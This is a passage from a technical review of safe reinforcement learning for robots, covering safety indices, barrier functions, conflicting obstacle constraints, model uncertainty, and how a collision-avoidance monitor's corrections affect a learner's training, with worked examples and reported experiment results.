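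The method starts from the old values of k and the multipliers. The matrix behind the sum-of-squares proof depends on the robot's dynamics, so a new payload can give it a negative eigenvalue and invalidate the proof. The proof holds again once every principal submatrix, formed by keeping the rows and columns with the same indices, has a non-negative determinant. The algorithm finds the lowest determinant and adjusts k and the multipliers in the direction that raises it. It repeats this until no determinant is negative. Engineers can derive the formulas for these adjustments in advance, so the robot only has to insert numbers.

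The demonstration uses a simulated two-joint arm that must not touch a wall. The strength of its motors can change, and a constant disturbance can act on its joints. The joint angles stay at least 10 degrees away from zero, because a joint near zero hardly affects the arm's reach towards the wall. The method also assumes that the robot can observe the changed parameters directly and that they change by a limited amount at a time.

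It gives no guarantee while the adjustment is under way. Even an instant update can put the robot outside the invariant set. A point robot that is 1.96 metres away and approaching at top speed has an index of 0 with k = 0.8 and 0.24 with k = 1. The robot can still stop in time, but after the update the monitor has to bring it back to the safe set, which requires a positive η.

### Recent work with fallback manoeuvres

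Motor limits are still a difficulty for control barrier functions too. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls checking a candidate function "notoriously challenging" for nonlinear systems with tight limits. Zinage and Bakolas (2025), in *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, combine safety, stability and motor limits in one function. They prove that their quadratic programme has a solution whenever such a function exists, and that one always exists under conditions they call mild. Their evidence for its performance comes from simulations.

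Several other recent papers use a *backup set*. The designer supplies a fallback manoeuvre that respects the motor limits, such as full braking, and a small set of states in which the robot can safely remain, such as standing still at a sufficient distance. The monitor predicts the result of starting the manoeuvre now, and restricts the learner's control so that the manoeuvre can still bring the robot safely into that set. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) applies the method to vehicles, and *Enforcing Mixed State-Input Constraints with Multiple Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses more than one fallback.

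With full braking as the fallback, the monitor could in principle wait until the point robot is 1.48 metres from the obstacle before intervening, the distance that the design rule could not reach. But the monitor has to predict a whole manoeuvre at every step, while the Safe Set Algorithm needs only the current rate of change. The result also depends on the fallback, since one that only brakes makes no use of a robot's ability to swerve around the obstacle. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) combines this approach with the sum-of-squares methods described above.

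## Handling crowded scenes and inaccurate models

The design rule for k covers one obstacle at a time and assumes exact equations for the robot and the obstacle. In a crowd, two obstacles can require opposite accelerations, which leaves the set of safe controls empty. With an inaccurate model, the set may contain unsafe controls.

### When two obstacles require opposite accelerations

Suppose the point robot (d_min = 1, k = 2, η = 0.5) is standing still while two obstacles approach it, one from the left and one from the right. Each is 1.19 metres away and moves at 0.21 metres per second. Both indices have just reached zero, since 1 − 1.19² + 2·0.21 ≈ 0, so the monitor has to act on both. The left obstacle's index changes at

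φ̇ = 2·1.19·0.21 − 2u_x ≈ 0.5 − 2u_x,

and it falls by at least 0.5 per second only if u_x ≥ 0.5. By symmetry, the right obstacle requires u_x ≤ −0.5. No acceleration satisfies both, however strong the motors are.

For each obstacle there is a control that lowers its index, so each index is valid on its own, but the monitor needs a single control that lowers both. Taking the larger of the two indices, as Zhao and colleagues do, doesn't remove the conflict, because when the two are equal the maximum falls only if both fall. A larger k reduces the acceleration that each obstacle requires, but the two required accelerations still point in opposite directions, and both requirements start to apply farther away.

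Two obstacles can leave the robot with no safe control even when they aren't exactly opposite each other. If each requires an acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared away from it and the motors can deliver 1.5, no safe control exists when the directions to the obstacles are more than about 141 degrees apart. With three obstacles spaced evenly around the robot, even unlimited motors wouldn't help, because the three directions away from the obstacles add up to zero and so no acceleration can point away from all three. Chen and Liu show a run of this kind, in which four obstacles closed in on the vehicle from three directions. No control met all the constraints, and the vehicle collided.

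The robot between two obstacles can still escape. If it accelerates upwards at 1.5 metres per second squared, it never comes closer than 1.10 metres to either obstacle. The quadratic programme can't find this escape because upward acceleration lowers the indices only after a delay. If the robot were already moving upwards at 0.8 metres per second in the same place, u_x = 0 would satisfy both constraints.

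*Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* uses the term method infeasibility for cases where a safe motion exists but the constraints exclude it. In its example, a humanoid's wrist is between two shelves, and the constraint for each shelf requires the wrist to move towards the other, although the arm could withdraw. The paper distinguishes this from inherent infeasibility, where a collision is physically unavoidable, and from kinematic infeasibility, where the arm's pose limits how fast the hand can move. An extended arm may be able to retreat at the required rate when a folded arm cannot, so one value of η may not suit both poses.

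Designing safety indices that never conflict seems infeasible for the simulated humanoid. It has 19 collision spheres, so with 50 obstacles there are 950 pairs that might touch, plus 29 pairs within the robot's own body. The paper cites an earlier method for making several constraints compatible, which took more than 1,000 seconds for a four-dimensional problem with two constraints.

Sun and colleagues are more optimistic in their description of the SPARK toolbox. They state that forward invariance and finite-time convergence still hold with many constraints, and they omit the proof, calling it an easy extension of the single-constraint case. The extension is easy only if there is always a control that satisfies every constraint at once. The humanoid paper, which shares three authors with the SPARK paper, argues that nobody can ensure this in cluttered scenes.

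### Remedies for an empty set

A monitor still has to send some command when the set is empty. Suppose the learner proposes u^r = (1, 0.5) between the two obstacles, so it wants to accelerate to the right and slightly upwards. The common remedies give very different results:

| Remedy | Control sent | Left index, change per second | Right index, change per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (learner's control passes) | (1, 0.5) | −1.5 | +2.5 |
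| Penalised slack, weight 0.01 | (0.94, 0.5) | −1.38 | +2.38 |
| Penalised slack, weight 10 | (0.01, 0.5) | +0.48 | +0.52 |
| Smallest violation first | (0, 0.5) | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Priority to the right obstacle | (−0.5, 0.5) | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Full braking | (0, 0) | +0.5 | +0.5 |

**Penalised slack.** A slack variable s_i ≥ 0 measures how far the control may miss obstacle i's constraint. The programme becomes

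minimise |u − u^r|² + q·(s_1² + s_2²) subject to L_fφ_i + L_gφ_i·u ≤ −η + s_i and the actuator limits.

The problem with slack always has a solution, because the slack can be as large as necessary. However, it trades off safety against staying close to the learner's proposed control u^r. With a penalty weight q of 0.01, the robot accelerates towards the right-hand obstacle almost as hard as the learner proposed. Even when a safe control exists, a quadratic penalty may allow a small violation to keep the control closer to u^r.

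The humanoid experiments show how hard it is to choose the weight. The researchers tried values from 1 to 900,000 on eight simulated tasks. Low weights gave better goal tracking but larger violations. In some tasks, raising the weight beyond a certain point worsened tracking without improving safety, and the best value differed between tasks.

The projected variant in *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* avoids this trade-off by solving two programmes. The first leaves out the learner's control, u^r, and finds the smallest total slack (the amount of violation allowed) that makes the constraints solvable. The second keeps that slack fixed and finds the control closest to u^r. In the example, the first programme gives a slack of 1 for each obstacle, which forces u_x = 0, but the upward acceleration still comes from the learner.

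In all eight tasks, this variant matched the best balance that the penalised version reached after tuning. The researchers call it tuning-free, but it still needs weights between constraints, which they set equal. They acknowledge that once any constraint is relaxed, they cannot bound the violation, so safety is no longer guaranteed. On the real robot, an operator guided both arms into a narrow cabinet and deliberately made risky movements. The monitor had to relax some constraints and still prevented several kinds of collision, but the paper does not report the number of trials or failures.

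The two-step method can also react sharply to small changes in position. If the robot is 1 millimetre above the line between the obstacles, accelerating upwards reduces both violations slightly, so the first programme returns the full 1.5 metres per second squared upwards. If the robot is 1 millimetre below the line, it returns the full 1.5 downwards. The penalised version with a weight of 10 changes its upward acceleration only from 0.5 to about 0.53 when the robot is a millimetre above the line.

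This sensitivity can also occur without relaxed constraints. In *Constructive Safety Control*, Wu, Tengfei Liu and Jiang (2024) warn that an optimisation with several safety constraints may have no solution, or one that is not Lipschitz continuous in the state. They reshape the set of permitted controls using a fixed set of directions, so that the chosen control changes more gradually, and test the method on a vehicle taking off vertically in narrow spaces. They assume that the forbidden zones don't overlap. They also set no limit on the control, so their result doesn't cover a robot whose motors are too weak to apply it.

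The monitor can prioritize the worst obstacle by enforcing the constraint with the highest index and dropping those that conflict with it. This fully protects the robot from that obstacle but gives it no protection from the others. In the example, the robot accelerates away from the right obstacle, and the left obstacle's index rises by 1.5 per second. The left obstacle soon becomes more dangerous and takes priority, and the robot may swing back and forth while both obstacles approach.

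Unequal slack weights give a softer priority. If the left obstacle's violation counts four times as much as the right one's, the weighted violation is smallest at u_x = 0.3. The humanoid paper suggests larger weights for powerful limbs or constraints closer to violation, but leaves testing them to future work.

As a fallback, the monitor can discard the learner's control and brake the robot to a stop. This gives up the task, but it works well among stationary obstacles if there is enough room to stop. A robot at rest outside the required distance has a negative index. Braking doesn't work here, because the robot is already at rest and the obstacles pass the 1-metre mark after 0.9 seconds. It also removes the learner's upward acceleration, which would have let the robot escape. Backup-set methods are safer than a fallback that starts only when the programme fails, because they check in advance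 that the manoeuvre can still succeed.

**Earlier constraints.** A control barrier function with λ = 1 limits the robot before the indices reach zero. With the obstacles 2 metres away, it allows u_x between −0.87 and 0.87. The range shrinks to the single value zero at 1.42 metres and is empty at shorter distances. The Safe Set Algorithm finds no safe control once the obstacles are 1.19 metres away or closer, so the barrier function reaches the same conflict 1.1 seconds earlier. The extra time helps only if something responds to the conflict, such as a planner that moves the robot upwards. As in Chen and Liu's crowd, the earlier constraints also restrict the robot near harmless obstacles.

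### Choosing a direction with more room

Chen and Liu try to avoid such traps by changing how the monitor chooses among safe controls. The plain algorithm considers only obstacles with a positive index, so its correction may push the robot towards an obstacle whose index is still negative. In one of their examples, this makes a robot oscillate between two obstacles. In another, an obstacle keeps pushing the robot back when the robot could have gone around it.

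Their adapted algorithm starts with every obstacle within a certain distance, whatever its index. It predicts each one's position over the next few time steps, assuming constant velocity. It then looks for the line through the robot with the largest total distance from the predicted positions. Such a line runs through the open space between the obstacles.

The line determines a matrix Q, which replaces the ordinary distance in the quadratic programme:

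minimise (u − u^r)ᵀQ(u − u^r) subject to the same constraints.

One eigenvector of Q is the line's normal, and its eigenvalue λ1 is the total distance from the predicted positions to the line. The other eigenvector points along the line, and its eigenvalue λ2 is the total distance from the predicted positions to a second line through the robot, perpendicular to the first.

Because λ1 is larger than λ2, the matrix favours corrections along the line, where the open space is. A change of size c adds λ1·c² to the programme's objective if it is along the normal, but only λ2·c² if it is along the line. Chen and Liu describe the opposite effect. They call the normal the safest direction and write that a larger λ1 projects the control more strongly towards it.

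The running example confirms this. The robot at (1.2, 0.9) must accelerate away from the obstacle at the origin by at least 1.583, and the learner proposes (−1, 1). Now add a stationary obstacle 2 metres directly above the robot. The robot is moving away from it, so its index is negative and it adds no constraint. The line with the most room runs to the right and slightly downwards, along (0.92, −0.38). For one predicted time step, λ1 is 3.14 and λ2 is 1.53. Without actuator limits, the three possible weightings give:

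| Weighting | Control sent |
|---|---|
| Equal in all directions (plain algorithm) | (0.43, 2.07) |
| Q as Chen and Liu's formula defines it | (0.81, 1.55) |
| Eigenvalues swapped, to match their description | (0.15, 2.44) |

All three satisfy the constraint. The formula reduces the acceleration towards the upper obstacle, while the swapped version increases it, so the error is in the description, not the formula. A programmer who worked from the description alone would get a monitor that steers towards the crowd.

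If all predicted positions lie on one line through the robot, as with the obstacles to the left and right, λ2 in the matrix is zero. The programme then does not penalise changes along the open line and may have no unique solution. Adding a small positive number to λ2 fixes this. Chen and Liu state that the perpendicular line has the smallest total distance. This is true for a sum of squared distances, but not always for a sum of distances.

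The adapted algorithm still has no solution when the set of safe controls is empty, because Q changes only which safe control it chooses. It also doesn't guarantee safety from obstacles with a negative index, because the weights only set a preference. In the 50-obstacle test, it reached the goal more often than the plain algorithm but did not collide less often. Chen and Liu note that the adaptation makes a difference only while the monitor is correcting the control, and that even then both versions often choose nearly the same control because they must satisfy the same constraints.

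### Obstacles that accelerate

Even a monitor that always finds a solution can be wrong about how an obstacle will move. If the obstacle has an acceleration a, the distance depends on the relative acceleration u − a, so

φ̇ = L_fφ + L_gφ·u + k·p̂·a.

The monitor doesn't know a, but the designer may know that its size is at most a_o. The last term is largest when the obstacle accelerates straight towards the robot, and then equals k·a_o. The robust constraint is therefore

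L_fφ + L_gφ·u + k·a_o ≤ −η.

With a_o = 0.3, the running example requires 2.667 − 2p̂·u + 0.6 ≤ −0.5, which gives p̂·u ≥ 1.883 instead of 1.583. The robot has to match the obstacle's worst-case acceleration on top of its own correction, whatever the value of k. If the obstacle doesn't accelerate, the index falls by 1.1 per second, more than the required 0.5.

Sensing errors also affect the decision to act. Suppose the running example's distance of 1.5 metres may be off by 0.05 metres and its approach speed of 1 metre per second by 0.1. The measured index is 0.75, but the true index could be as high as 1 − 1.45² + 2·1.1 = 1.10. A cautious monitor uses the highest possible index to decide whether to act, and the highest possible L_fφ in the constraint. If it used the measured index to decide, it might do nothing when that index is slightly negative but the true one is positive.

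### Errors in the effect of the control

A fixed margin works for obstacle acceleration because the error it causes doesn't depend on the robot's command. But the effect of an error in g(x), the function that multiplies the control, grows with the command. If the point robot's motors deliver only 80 to 120 percent of the commanded acceleration, the monitor has to use the 80 percent figure, and the running example requires a commanded acceleration of 1.583/0.8 = 1.979.

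Noren, Zhao and Liu (2019), in *Safe Adaptation with Multiplicative Uncertainties Using Robust Safe Set Algorithm*, address such errors for a robot that estimates its own parameters while it operates. Their monitor considers every g that the current estimate allows and requires the index to fall for all of them:

L_fφ + L_gφ·u ≤ −η for every possible g.

Even without limits on the control input, there may be no single control that lowers the safety index under every possible model. If one possible L_gφ is the exact opposite of another, any control that lowers the index under one model raises it under the other. Noren and colleagues prove that a safe control exists if the angle between any two possible L_gφ vectors is below 90 degrees by at least a fixed margin and every vector has at least some fixed positive length. This condition is stricter than necessary, since two vectors 120 degrees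 apart also allow a common safe control, midway between the two directions that lower the index.

When the proposed control is unsafe, the method replaces it with the smallest safe control, rather than the safe control closest to the proposal. In the running example with an exact model, the replacement is (1.267, 0.95), which accelerates directly away from the obstacle and discards the learner's sideways acceleration of 1.4. This is a disadvantage because the learner's attempts to go around the obstacle would have no effect while the monitor is replacing its controls.

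Their *composite index* adds a term for parameter uncertainty:

φ_R = d_min² − d² − k·ḋ + k_ξ·δᵀΞδ.

Here δ is the difference between the current parameter estimate and the midpoint of the range in which the true value must lie, Ξ is a matrix of weights, and k_ξ is a constant. The added term is never negative, so the ordinary index is zero or negative whenever φ_R ≤ 0. The term acts like a safety margin that changes over time, and the monitor has to make the whole sum fall even when the margin grows.

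However, this margin doesn't measure uncertainty directly. The margin stays large for a robot that has correctly learned that its mass is at the edge of the permitted range, but is zero for a robot that knows nothing about its mass and starts with the midpoint as its estimate. Noren and colleagues acknowledge that they expect the midpoint to be close to the truth. Their proof allows other non-negative terms, such as the size of the uncertainty, which would avoid this problem.

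The evidence comes from a simulated two-joint arm sharing its workspace with a cursor that follows three recorded human movements. The arm's link masses were uncertain by less than 4 percent in either direction. The plain monitor violated the distance requirement seven times in one trial when it used fixed, randomly chosen parameters. It had no violations when it used the adaptive estimates, and the robust versions had none either. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for good parameter estimation than for the robust constraint.

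The composite index increased the average distance from the cursor in every comparison, but it reduced productivity. The robust monitor reached 14 goals over the three trials without the extra term and 6 with it. The theory assumes unlimited control, but the simulation clipped the motor torques.

### Robustness within motor limits

*Persistently Feasible Robust Safe Control by Safety Index Synthesis* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2022) includes the motor limits and lets both f and g vary within known bounds that may depend on the state. Each possible model adds a linear constraint, so the programme has infinitely many constraints. The algorithm starts with a few models and finds the nearest control that is safe for them. It then looks for the model whose constraint this control violates most, adds that constraint and solves again. It converges to the nearest control that is safe for every model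 if the bounds have flat faces.

The index's constants come from an evolutionary search on a grid of states. To cover the states between the samples, the search requires the index to fall faster than necessary at each sample, by an amount that depends on the grid spacing and how quickly the functions can change. If every sample passes, a safe control exists everywhere, but a suitable index may still exist if some fail. Wei and colleagues report that, in tests on a planar robot and a Segway, their controller always found a control within the limits and was less conservative than the methods they compared it with.

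They also calculate that when the real error exceeds the assumed bounds, a robot with a proportional rate may leave the original set but stays in a larger one. For the point robot with k = 2, an obstacle acceleration of 0.3 that the monitor does not account for raises φ̇ by up to 0.6. With λ = 1, the index can reach at most 0.6, so the distance can shrink to 0.63 metres. With λ = 4, the index stays below 0.15 and the distance above 0.92 metres.

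With a constant rate η of at least 0.6, the same error cannot push the index above zero. If η is 0.5, the index may keep rising by 0.1 per second for as long as the obstacle accelerates, with no upper limit. A constant rate is therefore better when the designer can bound the error reliably, while a proportional rate limits the damage if the bound is wrong.

### Models learned from data

If the robot's equations are unknown, the monitor can use a model trained on recorded movements, which adds prediction errors of its own. In *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*, the monitor calculates an upper bound on the next index:

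U = φ(μ) + L·β·σ.

Here μ is the predicted next state, σ is the model's uncertainty about it, and L limits how much φ can change when the state changes. The factor β sets how many units of uncertainty to allow for, and it grows as the designer requires more confidence. If the predicted index is −0.10 and the uncertainty term is 0.06, U is −0.04 and the control passes. If the uncertainty term is 0.15, U is 0.05 and the monitor must search for another control, even though the prediction is the same.

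The paper's theorem holds with probability 1 − δ, but only for a single time step, so the guarantee could be weak over a long run. If δ is 1 percent and errors are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 100 steps is 63 percent. An error bound that holds for all states at once would avoid this accumulation. The paper draws on such bounds, but its theorem doesn't include the stronger guarantee.

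The theorem also assumes that in every state some control can increase ḋ by at least a fixed amount. This excludes configurations such as a straight arm pointing at the obstacle.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated two-joint arm next to a wall. They obtained k = 2.54 from 2,516 sampled movements. Every sampled state had a safe control with this value, whereas many had none with an arbitrary k of 0.1. The true index stayed below its upper bound throughout the two runs they show. The joints could turn at no more than 0.1 radians per second, so the arm was slow and its range of states was small.

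The more complex robots in Safety Gym would need far more samples, so the researchers switched to a deep Gaussian process, an approximation that handles more data but loses the guarantee. Over five random seeds, the learner committed about 1 percent as many violations with this monitor as without a monitor.

Neural networks can model more complicated robots, but the model is then no longer linear in the control. *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models* encodes the network in the online optimisation as a mixed-integer programme, in which some variables must be whole numbers. It finds the safety index offline with an evolutionary search. The paper reports no safety violations and solutions within 10⁻⁸ of the optimum.

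Mixed-integer programmes can take too long to solve inside a control loop. *Real-Time Safe Control of Neural Network Dynamic Models with Sound Approximation* (2024) instead uses an approximation that bounds the network's predictions, and designs the index for the worst next state within those bounds. If the sampling is dense enough, a safe control then exists even for that worst case.

Both methods guarantee safety only under the network's predictions, which can differ from the robot's actual behaviour. If the network predicts that braking will lower the index by 0.5 per second and the real brakes lower it by only 0.2, solving the optimisation exactly doesn't correct the error. The designer still needs a bound on the prediction error and has to add it to the constraint in the same way as k·a_o.

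## Connecting the monitor to the learner

The monitor can work with any learner, but it changes some of the learner's controls before they reach the motors. Because the learner trains on a record of its controls and their results, the engineer has to decide what that record contains and how the learner uses it.

### The training loop

The loop below suits a learner with an *actor* and a *critic*. The actor is the policy. The critic, written Q, is a second network that estimates the total future reward after a given control in a given state. Training adjusts the actor to increase this estimate. The *replay buffer* stores past time steps, from which the algorithm draws its training samples.

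```
create actor π, critic Q and an empty replay buffer B
for each episode:
    reset the world and read the state x
    until the robot reaches the goal, collides or runs out of time:
        u_r = π(x) + exploration noise
        compute the safety index φ_i for every obstacle i
        if every φ_i < 0:
            u = u_r
        else:
            u = control nearest to u_r that meets the actuator limits
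                and the constraint of every obstacle with φ_i ≥ 0
            if no such control exists: u = fallback control
        send u to the motors; read the reward r and next state x'
        store (x, u_r, u, r, x') in B
        update Q and π with a sample from B
        x = x'
```

Storing both the proposed control u_r and the executed control u takes little memory and leaves the other choices open. At steps where the programme has no solution, the fallback control follows a different rule from the projection, so a further entry can mark those steps.

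### A hidden or a visible monitor

The simplest design treats the monitor as part of the environment. The learner sends its proposed control u_r and observes the reward and the next state, but does not observe whether the robot executed a different control. An existing learning algorithm needs no changes to work this way. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares this design with one in which the projection is the last layer of the policy. In the second design, the critic evaluates executed controls, and the training algorithm differentiates through the quadratic programme to compute how a change in the proposed control would change the executed one.

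Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the learner differentiates through the projection or the projection is hidden from it. For algorithms such as A2C, which draws its controls at random and whose critic rates only states, the individual updates are also identical. The updates differ for algorithms such as TD3 (Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), whose policy gives a single control per state and whose critic rates that control. In their tests, differentiating through the projection took 3 to 12 times as much computing time as hiding it.

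Chen and Liu use a design between these two. Their monitor is a separate module, so the learner can record which control the robot executed, but no gradient passes through the projection.

Whatever the design, the learner should observe everything that determines the correction. Chen and Liu's policy receives only the states of the vehicle and the closest obstacle, while the monitor takes into account every obstacle with a positive index. In the running example, the monitor changes the proposal (−1, 1) to (0.427, 2.070). If a second, more distant obstacle limited the upward acceleration to 1, the monitor would send (1.229, 1) instead. If the learner observed only the closest obstacle, the same proposal in the same observed state would sometimes send the robot upwards and sometimes to the right.

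### Which control gets the credit

Suppose the learner in the running example proposes a slight acceleration towards the obstacle, the monitor brakes instead, and the robot avoids the obstacle and reaches the goal. If the buffer pairs the proposed acceleration with the reward, the learner learns to associate that acceleration with a success that the braking made possible. Chen and Liu argue that this mismatch introduces errors into the training data and makes learning less efficient.

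Whether this is an error depends on what the critic is supposed to estimate. If the monitor always responds to the same proposal in the same way, proposing (−1, 1) leads to that outcome, and the critic's estimate is correct as long as the monitor stays in place. But the record loses information. The monitor also changes (−2.6, −0.2) to (0.427, 2.070), because that proposal has the same sideways component, even though it accelerates much harder towards the obstacle. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. An accurate critic gives both proposals the same value, so its slope in the direction of the obstacle is zero and gives no information about which proposal is closer to being safe.

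This can keep the learner from finding better controls. Suppose the best response is to accelerate away from the obstacle at 2.5 metres per second squared, harder than the required 1.583. If the actor proposes zero acceleration in that direction and the exploration noise has a standard deviation of 1, about 6 percent of the noisy proposals exceed 1.583 and provide data on harder braking. If the actor proposes −1, only about 0.5 percent do. An inaccurate critic may help, because a network that smooths over the flat region can still have a useful slope there.

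Storing the executed control instead of the proposal avoids the aliasing but requires other changes. The buffer then contains only controls that passed the monitor, so the critic has no data on unsafe ones. A standard critic update also evaluates the actor's next control, which has to go through the projection first. Otherwise the update relies on the critic's estimate for a control that the robot would never execute. The actor's update has the same problem. Changing only the stored control can therefore replace a harmless ambiguity with errors in both updates.

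### When a projected policy stays optimal

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) analyzes how the projection affects three kinds of learning. In this analysis, the critic evaluates the executed controls.

In Q-learning there is no separate actor. The algorithm picks the control with the lowest estimated cost, and the monitor projects it. The projected control is generally not the best safe control, since the nearest point to an optimum need not have the lowest cost. In the running example, let a be the acceleration along p̂, the direction away from the obstacle, and s the sideways acceleration. Suppose the cost is

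(a + 0.2)² + (s − 1.4 − 0.5(a + 0.2))²,

so that swerving becomes more useful as the robot brakes harder. The lowest cost is at the learner's proposal, a = −0.2 and s = 1.4. The monitor raises a to 1.583 and leaves s at 1.4, which costs 3.98. With s = 2.29 the cost would be 3.18. Gros and colleagues recommend minimising the estimated cost over the safe controls directly, without a projection. If the critic is a neural network, however, this minimisation is no longer a quadratic programme and may be too slow for a control loop.

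Algorithms with a deterministic actor can keep the projection if they correct the gradient. The critic's slope at the executed control gives the direction of change that would raise the return, but the projection may cancel part of that change. Gros and colleagues therefore multiply the slope by a matrix M, which for linear constraints removes the part that points across an active boundary. In the running example, if accelerating further to the left would help, the slope might be (−1, 0). M turns it into (−0.36, 0.48), which runs along the boundary. Without M, the update would also push the proposal towards the obstacle, a change the monitor cancels. The gradient would then be biased, and training may settle on a policy that is not even locally optimal.

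The correction also keeps the actor from learning anything from states where M is zero. For example, with each component of the acceleration limited to 1.5, the nearest safe control was (0.854, 1.5), at the corner where the safety constraint and an actuator limit meet. M is zero there. When Markgraf and colleagues trained TD3 with the projection inside the policy, several runs failed to converge, whereas all runs with the hidden monitor converged.

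If the policy draws its controls at random, the update multiplies the change in parameters that would make a control more likely by the control's *advantage*, meaning how much better it turned out than the policy's average. Gros and colleagues prove that the parameter change must be computed for the control the policy drew, and the advantage for the control the robot executed.

Using the executed control in both places gives the wrong gradient. Suppose the policy draws the acceleration along p̂ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each extra unit of executed acceleration lowers the return by 1. Raising the mean then changes the return at a rate of −0.057, because only 5.7 percent of the draws exceed 1.583 and affect what the robot does. With the executed control in both places, the estimate is −0.018, about a third of the true rate.

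These results assume that the programme has a solution and that its active constraints are independent, so they don't cover steps with a fallback control. Even an unbiased gradient guarantees at most a local optimum. The paper's simulation covers one two-dimensional system with the corrected gradient and does not measure how much worse an uncorrected learner would perform.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) analyses the hidden monitor and reaches a more favourable conclusion. It treats the proposals as the actions in a new decision problem whose environment includes the monitor. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges on this one, and the optimal policy, run through the same monitor, earns as much as the best safe policy. This doesn't contradict Gros and colleagues' result for Q-learning, because here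 the critic rates proposals and already accounts for the projection.

The theorem requires a perfect monitor, which intervenes only when a control would take the robot out of the largest set in which it can stay safe. The Safe Set Algorithm is more cautious. With k chosen by the design rule, the point robot's monitor acts 0.48 to 0.87 metres earlier than full braking would require. For such a monitor, the same argument guarantees only the best return among the behaviours it permits. The theorem also assumes a fixed monitor, so it doesn't cover training during which engineers retune the index or update a learned model of the robot.

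Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of benchmark environments, with five random seeds. With a monitor that simulated a fallback manoeuvre before accepting each control, the learner had no violations and earned at least as much reward as the same learner without a monitor. A monitor that relied on a learned estimate of safety allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without a monitor.

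### Penalties and demonstrations

An engineer can restore the missing slope by penalising corrections. The learner then receives

r − w·|u^r − u|²,

where w is a weight. The running example's correction has a length of 1.783, so the penalty is 3.18w. For the proposal (−2.6, −0.2), which leads to the same executed control, it is 14.3w. The critic can now distinguish the two, and the actor moves towards proposals that need less correction. But the learner no longer maximises the original reward, and with a large w it may avoid useful routes on which the monitor often intervenes.

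Markgraf and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 on four simulated tasks, with seven training runs each, and report the best weight. With A2C, the penalty clearly improved the return on the tasks of balancing a pendulum and a quadrotor, where the goal lies well inside the safe region. It slightly reduced the return when a robot had to take the shortest path around obstacles. That task is closer to the point robot's, since a good path runs near the boundary. On the pendulum, large weights sometimes reduced the return considerably.

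If the projection is inside the policy, a penalty on the reward can't fix the gradient. One alternative is to add the squared correction at each step to the actor's loss, which moves unsafe proposals to the boundary but no further. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates all future penalties and can also move proposals into the interior. With TD3, the second critic did better on the two balancing tasks and on managing a building's energy, while the per-step loss did better on navigating around obstacles.

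Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, compared, in simulation and on a small Crazyflie drone, several ways of including a safety filter in training. They conclude that a controller trained with the filter performs better than one given the filter only after training, because it learns to account for the filter's corrections.

Chen and Liu instead use the corrections as demonstrations. Their algorithm keeps two buffers, one for the learner's own controls and one for the monitor's, and draws from them in a fixed ratio. Each demonstration contains a control that the robot executed and its result. Unlike a typical demonstrator, the monitor has no information about the goal. Its corrections show how to avoid a collision with the smallest change to the learner's proposed control.

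### Exploration noise

The noise has to be added before the monitor corrects the control. The corrected control (0.427, 2.070) lies on the boundary of the safe controls, so symmetric noise added afterwards would make it unsafe half the time. Noise added before the projection can't make the control unsafe, but when the monitor corrects a proposal for one obstacle, only the part of the noise parallel to the boundary reaches the motors.

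Chen and Liu also tested two exploration methods besides adding noise to each control. *Parameter space noise* changes the weights of the policy network at the start of an episode, so the vehicle explores in a consistent way until the episode ends. *Random network distillation* trains one network to predict the output of another, randomly initialised network. The prediction error is large in unfamiliar states, and the algorithm adds it to the reward as a bonus for novelty. Without a monitor, this bonus can lead the vehicle into collisions that it hasn't yet experienced.

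### Chen and Liu's experiment

In Chen and Liu's experiment, a vehicle with acceleration control starts at the bottom of a field and has to reach a green area at the top. The field contains 50 obstacles between the start and the goal, which start in random positions and accelerate at random. The reward is sparse and gives no indication of progress before the goal. Every version uses TD3 as the learner, and Chen and Liu trained each one with ten random seeds.

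They measured safety over the first 50 episodes of training. In separate runs, they measured how many episodes each learner took to reach an average reward of 1,900 over its most recent 20 episodes. If a run had not reached that average by episode 1,000, they recorded it as taking 1,000 episodes. A failure is an episode in which the vehicle neither reaches the goal nor collides.

| Learner | Success | Failure | Collision | Episodes to threshold | Steps to threshold |
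|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 alone | 2% | 66.3% | 31.7% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| TD3, parameter noise | 3.6% | 76.8% | 19.6% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| TD3, novelty bonus | 5.2% | 49.5% | 47.8% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Monitor | 50.2% | 49% | 0.8% | 254 | 240,000 |
| Adapted monitor | 68.6% | 30% | 1.4% | 245 | 230,000 |
| Monitor, parameter noise | 40.4% | 58.3% | 1.3% | 251 | 240,000 |
| Monitor, novelty bonus | 71.4% | 27.2% | 1.4% | 23 | 6,183 |
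| Monitor, demonstrations | 89.8% | 9.4% | 0.8% | 26 | 8,464 |
| Monitor, penalty | 43.8% | 55.2% | 1.0% | 331 | 320,000 |

The monitor reduced collisions from 31.7 to 0.8 percent, far too large a difference to be due to chance, but the vehicle still failed to complete the task in 49 percent of episodes. In one recorded run, obstacles kept pushing it back until it stayed at the bottom. The adapted monitor, which favours corrections towards open space, reduced these failures to 30 percent but hardly changed the training time.

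Exploring with a novelty bonus raised TD3's collision rate from 31.7 to 47.8 percent without the monitor. With the monitor, the bonus raised the success rate from 50.2 to 71.4 percent, at a collision rate of 1.4 percent. Parameter noise did not help the monitored learner. Chen and Liu suggest that it explores too little for such a difficult environment.

Learning from the monitor's controls as demonstrations gave the highest success rate, 89.8 percent, and reduced the steps to the threshold from 240,000 to 8,464. The novelty bonus reduced them further, to 6,183, although Chen and Liu conclude that demonstrations speed up training most.

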